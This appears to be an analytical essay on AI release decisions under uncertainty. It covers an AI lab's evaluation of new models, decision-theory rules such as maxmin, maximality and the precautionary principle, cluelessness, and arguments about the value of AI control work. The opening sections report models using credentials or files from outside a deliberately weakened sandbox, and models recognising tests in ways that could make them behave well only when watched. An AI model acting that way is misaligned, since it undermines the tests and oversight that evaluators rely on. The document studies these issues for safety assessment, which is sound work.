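A recent assessment by Anthropic shows how hard it can be to know how many dangerous systems a test would let through. On November 9, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced two versions of one model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organizations that Anthropic has approved. The option was to release the model, and the uncertainty was how it would behave in real use.

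Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes situations as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company had tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for running software). It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

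But suspicion of being tested appeared in both new versions' outputs more often than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behavior harder to predict. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would be like a harmful measure that passes its test.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic also looked for signs that a model suspected a test without saying so. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states to review transcripts from an automated audit of its behavior. A judge then scored how far the model treated the situation as a test. A high score meant that this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice.

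| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Audit transcripts with a high score for awareness of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

These figures give some reason to doubt that awareness of testing explains the good result in the sandbox. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness scores, yet Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox more than six times as often. But the comparison is weak because the scores come from a different set of tests and the models differ in other ways.

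The awareness score also does not show whether a model behaves better or worse because it suspects a test. It might become more cautious, or take more risks because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. According to cheema, Anthropic's report on the model gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

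To see why the size matters, suppose there was a 10% chance before testing that the model was unsafe, and that a safe model always passes. If 20% of unsafe models would pass, the chance that a model which passes is unsafe is about 2%. If 60% would pass, it is about 6%, almost three times as high, even though the test result is the same. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's rating of "low" does not correspond to any particular probability.

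Other evidence can make up for a weak test. Anthropic also relied on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from its own use of the model, research into the model's internals, and outside testing. If a second, independent check caught half of the unsafe models that passed the first, the 6% would fall to about 3%, but the second check might add almost nothing if both depended on the model not suspecting a test. Monitoring ordinary use is valuable partly because the model is doing real work.

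Anthropic's case for safety rests partly on safeguards that could prevent harm if it fails to detect an unsafe model in advance. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely in the company's earlier models and that, if it existed, safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. The report listed as a limitation that models might recognize tests more often than the company believed.

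For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described what had changed since the earlier assessment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agrees with the rating of "low", but worries that this method could let Anthropic rely on the same argument for too long, because it can dismiss each small change in turn. Thezvi also asks what results from the tests for biological and cyber risks would have changed Anthropic's mind. If none would have, the tests could not have improved the decision about whether to release the model, however accurate they were.

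## Choosing a measure whose effects have no agreed probabilities

The value of a test depended on the government's initial estimate that the measure had a 60% chance of working. For many measures, nobody can defend such an estimate. The same measure lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6% if it works and raises it to 14% if it backfires. If nobody has any idea which is more likely, option uncertainty is at its most severe. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing in this situation.

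The most cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The measure could raise the risk to 14%, while doing nothing leaves it at 10%, so under this rule the government should do nothing. The rule applies however far-fetched the worst case is. It would also rule out a measure that cut the risk to 1% if it worked but raised it to 10.1% if it backfired.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a weighted average of the best and worst cases. If the best case gets weight w, the measure scores 6w + 14(1 − w), which is below 10 if w is more than one-half. The weight expresses how optimistic the government wants to be, so it could be set at 0.6 without anyone believing that the measure has a 60% chance of working. Another rule compares options by regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative would have in the same circumstances. Adopting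 a measure that backfires gives a regret of 4 points, as does rejecting one that would have worked, so this rule ranks the two options equally.

### Sets of probabilities

Complete ignorance of the probabilities is unusual. The government's advisers might agree that the measure's chance of working is between 0.3 and 0.8, but have no evidence that narrows the range further. The expected risk with the measure is then 11.6% if the chance is 0.3 and 7.6% if it is 0.8. The expected risk equals the 10% risk of doing nothing when the chance is 0.5, so some chances in the range favor the measure and others favor doing nothing.

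Many people do not treat unknown odds as if they lay in the middle of their possible range, although one could. Bradley and Drechsler recount an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely. In both cases people chose the bet whose odds they knew.

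Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), stated a rule that fits these choices. It uses a set C of probability functions and values an option f by its lowest expected utility on any of them:

V(f) = the minimum of E_P[u(f)] over all P in C

In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of drawing black can be anything from zero to two-thirds. A bet on black is therefore worth no more than a bet that cannot win, while a bet on red is worth a one-third chance of winning.

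The rule favors doing nothing because it uses the safety measure's highest expected risk, 11.6%. But it is less strict than comparing worst results. If the advisers could raise the lower limit from 0.3 to 0.55, the highest expected risk would fall to 9.6%, and the government should adopt the measure even though it could still backfire.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on preferences, as Savage did for expected utility. The most distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion, which requires that if someone considers two acts equally good, they consider a mixture of them at least as good as either. Suppose two measures each lead to a risk of 6% if they work and 14% if they backfire. Exactly one of them will work, and each one's chance of working is between 0.3 and 0.7. The highest expected risk for each measure is then 11.6%. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them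 gives a risk of 10% whichever one works, so a government that follows the rule would rather toss the coin.

Bradley and Drechsler say the rule is arguably too conservative and mention some alternatives. One is to take a weighted average of the highest and lowest expected utilities, which favors the measure here if the lower risk, 7.6%, gets more than 40% of the weight. Another is to weight the probabilities themselves. Weighting those from 0.3 to 0.8 equally gives an average chance of 0.55 and an expected risk of 9.6%, so the measure is better. But a government that could justify those weights could also have justified a single probability of 0.55.

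### Rules that permit either option

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) objects that rationality may allow the pessimism of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule but surely does not require it. Mogensen finds the maximality rule at least as plausible as its rivals. Under this rule, one option is better than another only if it has higher expected utility on every probability in the set. Adopting the safety measure has higher expected utility than not adopting it on some of the advisers' probabilities and lower on others, so the rule permits the government to do either.

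This is different from a tie, which any small improvement would break. Suppose engineers improve the measure so that the risk is 5.5% if it works and 13.5% if it backfires. The expected risk now ranges from 11.1% to 7.1%, which is still higher than the risk of doing nothing under some of the probabilities and lower under others. The improved measure is better than the original, but neither is better or worse than doing nothing.

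*Objective and Subjective Rationality* proposes using both rules with the same set of probabilities. A choice is "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's. Neither adopting nor rejecting the measure is objectively rational, but rejecting it is subjectively rational. An official could therefore have a rule for deciding but no argument that would convince a colleague who weighs the evidence differently.

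With more than two options, maximality can permit one that is not best under any probability. Suppose a government can order laboratories to publish their safety research, order them to keep it secret, or leave the decision to them. Leaving it to them carries a risk of 10%. If openness helps defenders more than attackers, the risk is 6% with publication and 13% with secrecy. If it doesn't, the risk is 14% with publication and 5% with secrecy. Whatever the probability that openness helps, one of the two orders has an expected risk of 9.5% or less, so leaving the decision to the laboratories is never the best option. But if all the government knows is that this probability lies between 0.3 and 0.8, neither order is better than leaving the decision to the laboratories across the whole range, so maximality permits the government to leave it to them.

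A stricter rule, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule, permits only options that are best under at least one probability in the set. It would forbid doing nothing here, as well as the usual pair of choices in Ellsberg's experiment. People who think it reasonable to prefer a known risk to an unknown one should therefore favor maximality.

The philosopher Adam Elga found a more serious problem for maximality, restated here for safety measures. Suppose one measure lowers the risk by 3 points if rivals comply and raises it by 2 points if they do not, while a second raises it by 2 points if they comply and lowers it by 3 points if they do not. Adopting both lowers the risk by one point either way. If the chance that rivals comply is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, either measure alone might raise or lower the expected risk. Under maximality, a government may therefore reject the first measure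 and then the second, and so miss the certain one-point reduction. A government that plans ahead and follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would adopt both. In other sequences of choices, however, that rule can require people to pay to avoid free information.

### When doing nothing is also uncertain

We have assumed so far that doing nothing carries a known risk of 10%, but in practice that risk is uncertain too. Suppose it could be anything from 5% to 20%. The most cautious rule then favors the measure, because its worst case is 14% and the worst case of doing nothing is 20%. Hurwicz's rule also favors the measure unless the best case gets more than six-sevenths of the weight. More weight on the best case now favors doing nothing, whereas it favored the measure when the risk of doing nothing was known.

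Caution about AI therefore does not by itself favor action or inaction. A worst-case rule also gives much influence to whoever describes the scenarios. An opponent of the measure can reverse the result by describing a way it could lead to a risk of 21%, and a supporter can reverse it again by describing a worse scenario for doing nothing.

Comparing two ranges can also hide agreement, because the risks with and without a measure may depend on the same unknown facts. Suppose a measure removes a tenth of the risk, whatever its size. The risk with the measure then ranges from 4.5% to 18%, which overlaps almost completely with the original 5% to 20%, even though the measure lowers the risk in every case. In the original example, the measure might work where the risk would otherwise be 20% and backfire where it would otherwise be 5%. It would then lower the expected risk if its chance of working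 were above about 39%. The advisers' range includes that figure, so they would still disagree.

### The precautionary principle

Policymakers who want to avoid such calculations often turn to the precautionary principle, particularly in Europe. Vredenburgh states it roughly as saying that a decision-maker should not choose policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. The principle seems to support a ban on powerful AI if extinction is likely enough. But a ban that might backfire could also be likely enough to cause very serious harm. If a 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to trigger the principle, it forbids both doing nothing and adopting the measure in the example.

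Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, raises the further difficulty that the principle does not specify whether to judge choices one at a time or together. Suppose it forbids anything that adds more than one percentage point to the risk of extinction, and each new AI model adds a tenth of a point. Each model is allowed, but a hundred of them add about 9.5 points. Even near the limit, one more model seems to make no difference, because the limit is vague. Judged alone, each model also has large benefits, so Vredenburgh thinks the principle is likely to require developing it. But the principle as stated only forbids choices, so the reason to develop the model would come from the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits that applies when the principle does not.

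Vredenburgh expects, from how politicians have dealt with climate change, that they will judge the choices one at a time. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem, but they think an ideal decision-maker who applied the principle would ban AI development at some point. One reason is that each year's development makes further development more likely, which the decision-maker should take into account. If this year's work adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk directly, but raises the chance of reaching a stage with a 20% risk by ten percentage points, it adds about two points indirectly.

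Their other reason is that a steadily growing risk must eventually exceed any limit the principle allows, even if nobody can tell exactly when. This argument holds only if the limit applies to the accumulated risk, because the model that crosses it may add no more risk than the one before. The limit may also be crossed too late, since they expect a ban to become harder to achieve every year.

### Cluelessness

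Some philosophers think that people may have no idea whether an action does more good than harm, which is a deeper problem than a missing probability. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves separated a harmless form of this worry from a serious one. The harmless form arises when, for example, someone helps a person across the road. This slightly delays other people, which affects who meets whom and which children they conceive, and one of the descendants could be a murderous dictator. But not helping could have the same result, and there is no more reason to expect it in one case than in the other, so these possibilities cancel out when one calculates expected value.

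In the serious form, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable effects would be substantially better than another's, other reasons to think they would be substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives affects population size, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides about whether a larger population is good. Preventing an AI accident raises the same problem, because engineers may learn from preventing it but governments may lose their best opportunity for a ban. These considerations differ in kind, so it would be a mistake to assume that they cancel out.

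Greaves suggests that people in this position should perhaps have a set of probabilities, some of which favor each action, and considers several rules for choosing. One is the maximality rule under another name. Another, more restrictive rule permits an action only if no alternative is better on any probability in the set. In the safety measure example, it would forbid adopting the measure and also forbid doing nothing. Greaves also describes a skeptical reply, which may be correct, that each person could settle on a probability and act on it, and that the remaining discomfort would have no rational basis.

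Mogensen combines sets of probabilities with maximality and concludes that someone who cares equally about everyone, now and in the future, need not prefer giving to a bed-net charity over giving to one that grants wishes to sick children. This is because so many people could live in the future that even a minute change in extinction risk would matter more than the lives saved today, and nobody knows which donation would reduce that risk. Mogensen cannot prove that the evidence is this unclear and relies on intuition for that step.

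Mogensen doubts that work on AI risk avoids this problem, even though its purpose is to reduce the risk of extinction. There is little good evidence that efforts such as raising awareness of the dangers of AI achieve their aims, and none is likely to appear soon. But AI safety differs from distributing bed nets, where a side effect could outweigh the intended benefit because only the side effect concerns extinction. In AI safety, the intended benefit and the feared side effect can be of the same kind and of similar size, so evidence about how well a measure works can change the decision.

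### Unawareness and AI control

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies a similar argument to AI safety. Unawareness includes state-space uncertainty, since some possible futures have not occurred to anyone. It also includes futures that people can describe only roughly, such as "misaligned AI takes over", which could mean human extinction or an AI that leaves people a share of space. DiGiovanni evaluates each strategy under every plausible way of filling in these details, and calls one strategy better than another only if it does better under all of them.

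The example is work on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they are misaligned. DiGiovanni divides the future into four possibilities. In the first three, rogue AI, relatively benevolent people or relatively malevolent people determine which values prevail as civilization spreads into space. The fourth covers everything else. Each possibility has a range for how good it would be and a range for how much control work would change its probability. For example, control work could lower the probability of a rogue AI future by up to two percentage points, but it could also raise it by up to one point by making companies complacent. The net effect of control work is the sum of the changes in probability, each multiplied by the value of that future.

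DiGiovanni then varies the assumptions in three pairs of calculations. Within each pair, a change in one assumption reverses the result.

| Assumption that changes | More favorable version | Net effect | Less favorable version | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a future shaped by benevolent people | 2 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Change in the chance of a rogue AI future | −0.5 points | +0.0005 | +0.5 points | −0.0045 |
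| What replaces the rogue AI futures that control work prevents | Benevolent people | +0.0010 | Benevolent people in a fifth of cases, something else in the rest | −0.0003 |

DiGiovanni admits that the numbers are made up and regards this as the point, since nobody has grounds for more precise ones. Averaging them would also be arbitrary. DiGiovanni concludes that concern for everyone's good gives no reason to prefer control work to doing nothing.

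The first pair depends on whether a future shaped by benevolent people would be better than one shaped by rogue AI, not on what control work would do. The rogue AI future has a value of 0.7 in the less favorable version and 0.2 in the other. Someone whose aim is human survival can set that comparison aside. The other two pairs contain option uncertainty, because they depend on whether control work would reduce the chance of an AI takeover and whether it would make some other disaster, such as a war with new weapons, more likely. Research on how companies use control methods could narrow the first of these ranges, but it is much harder to see what would narrow the second.

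### Replies to the argument

Unknown effects would cancel out if they were as likely to be good as bad. DiGiovanni (2026), in a later summary also called *Cluelessness*, argues that learning of a new danger breaks this symmetry, because it should change what people expect from the dangers they have not yet discovered. It is unclear how much their expectations should change. People may tend to notice the effects that make action look good or, if they are cautious, the ones that make it look bad.

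Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, accept that probabilities may be imprecise, but they do not think any reasonable set includes a probability on which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni believes they underestimate how often such work could backfire. Both sides may be right about different things, since a wide range of projects could be beneficial on every reasonable probability even if some of them, such as a badly planned ban, are not.

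Other critics point out that people make sensible decisions every day without ever being fully aware of the consequences. DiGiovanni replies that in ordinary life people understand the mechanisms better and have a record of success. In August 2026 the EA Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible, held *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, which produced further objections. *The Train to Arbitraryland* argues that it is unclear at what point understanding becomes too coarse for anyone to trust a best guess. That point matters for AI policy because safety measures, from filters to worldwide bans, differ greatly in how well people understand their effects.

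A different kind of reply gives up comparing total consequences. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* recommends beginning with the reasons for and against particular actions. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, look for an answer in the difference between deciding rationally and choosing the option that is in fact best. A simple rule of thumb might be a rational way to decide even for someone who cannot estimate the long-term effects. DiGiovanni objects that such a rule supports an action on grounds of its overall consequences only if there is some reason to think the rule tracks them.

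Even if DiGiovanni is right, governments still have grounds for choosing a measure. The argument applies to people who weigh all consequences for everyone at all times, and DiGiovanni accepts that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can guide action. A government with duties to its present citizens may reasonably give most weight to the next few decades, when a measure's effects are easier to foresee, though it would still have to deal with the range from 0.3 to 0.8.

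### Plans that work tolerably in many futures

Planners who face this kind of doubt about water supplies or sea levels often use robust decision-making, a method developed at the US research institute RAND. They calculate how a proposed plan would perform in many possible futures, without first agreeing on how likely each one is. They then look for the conditions in which the plan does badly, change it to deal with them, and repeat the process. They aim for a plan that performs acceptably in most futures, even if another plan would be better in any particular one.

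The table illustrates this with the example of a slowdown. It gives invented risks of catastrophe in four futures, which differ in whether rivals would follow the slowdown and whether safety research is easy or hard.

| Plan | Rivals follow, research is easy | Rivals follow, research is hard | Rivals do not follow, research is easy | Rivals do not follow, research is hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
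| Carry on at full speed | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% | 10 points |
| Slow down whatever rivals do | 4% | 10% | 8% | 25% | 5 points |
| Slow down, but resume after six months if rivals do not follow | 4% | 11% | 6% | 21% | 1 point |

In every future, the last plan is at most one point worse than the best plan for that future. Someone sure of which future would come about might choose differently, but people who disagree about the future could all accept this plan as a compromise. Its weakness is that it may turn into the plan above it if governments cannot tell within six months whether rivals have slowed down. Governments could improve the plan by paying for better inspections before the slowdown starts.

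Looking for a robust plan reduces the need for probabilities, but it does not remove state-space uncertainty, because the plan is tested only against the futures that someone has included. Planners also should not count the futures in which a plan succeeds as if each were equally likely, since they could change the score by dividing one future into several.

The number of combinations grows quickly as planners add unknowns, so they may want to hand the work to AI. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, warned that organizations were turning to language models for policy and strategy without good evidence that the models were competent at it. Models have become far more capable since then, but Pilditch also argued that deep uncertainty limits how accurate any reasoner can be. A better model can examine more futures, but it has no additional records of past bans on powerful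 AI to draw on.

### Measures that can be undone

The conditional slowdown does well because governments can reverse it. Reversibility can also settle the dispute over the original measure. Suppose the government adopts that measure for a trial period, watches the results and withdraws it if it backfires. Because of the delay and the cost of monitoring, the risk is 6.5% if the measure works and 11% if it does not. If the measure has a 30% chance of working, the expected risk is 9.65%, and if it has an 80% chance, the expected risk is 7.4%. The trial is better than doing nothing at every probability in the advisers' range, so they can all support it despite disagreeing about how likely the measure is to work.

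People may value flexibility even when they cannot say what they might learn. Someone who expects to order fish at a restaurant next month may prefer one that also serves meat, without being able to name anything that would change their mind. According to Bradley and Drechsler, the economist David Kreps argued in 1992 that people express their anticipation of unforeseen events through such preferences. They add that theories of this kind do not address how a person ought to deal with the unforeseen. Keeping choices open is a sensible response, but it means giving up other benefits, and the theory gives no way to decide how much to give up.

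One drawback of a temporary measure in AI policy is that it may work less well. Laboratories that expect a pause to end may keep their research teams together and prepare to resume at full speed. If this raised the risk under a successful trial from 6.5% to 8%, the expected risk at the lower end of the advisers' range would be 10.1%, and the advisers would disagree again. They would also disagree if the risk under a successful trial stayed at 6.5% but the government noticed only half of all failures in time, because the expected risk at the lower end would then be 10.7%.

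DiGiovanni gives another reason to doubt the value of waiting to learn more. Research might lead to a measure that is better than doing nothing on every probability, but that measure may still not be better on every probability than what people would have done without the research. If it isn't, the maximality rule gives them no reason to do the research. Similarly, the trial is better than doing nothing, but a government that would otherwise have chosen another uncertain measure would need to compare the trial with that measure.

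Some measures have effects that cannot be undone. A government can repeal a ban, but it cannot bring back researchers who have settled abroad, or make a rival forget what it learned while others had stopped. Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If a ban becomes harder to achieve as AI spreads, a government that postpones one to keep its options open may lose the chance to impose it. It could reduce that risk while it waits by requiring hospitals, banks and power companies to show that they can still operate without AI.
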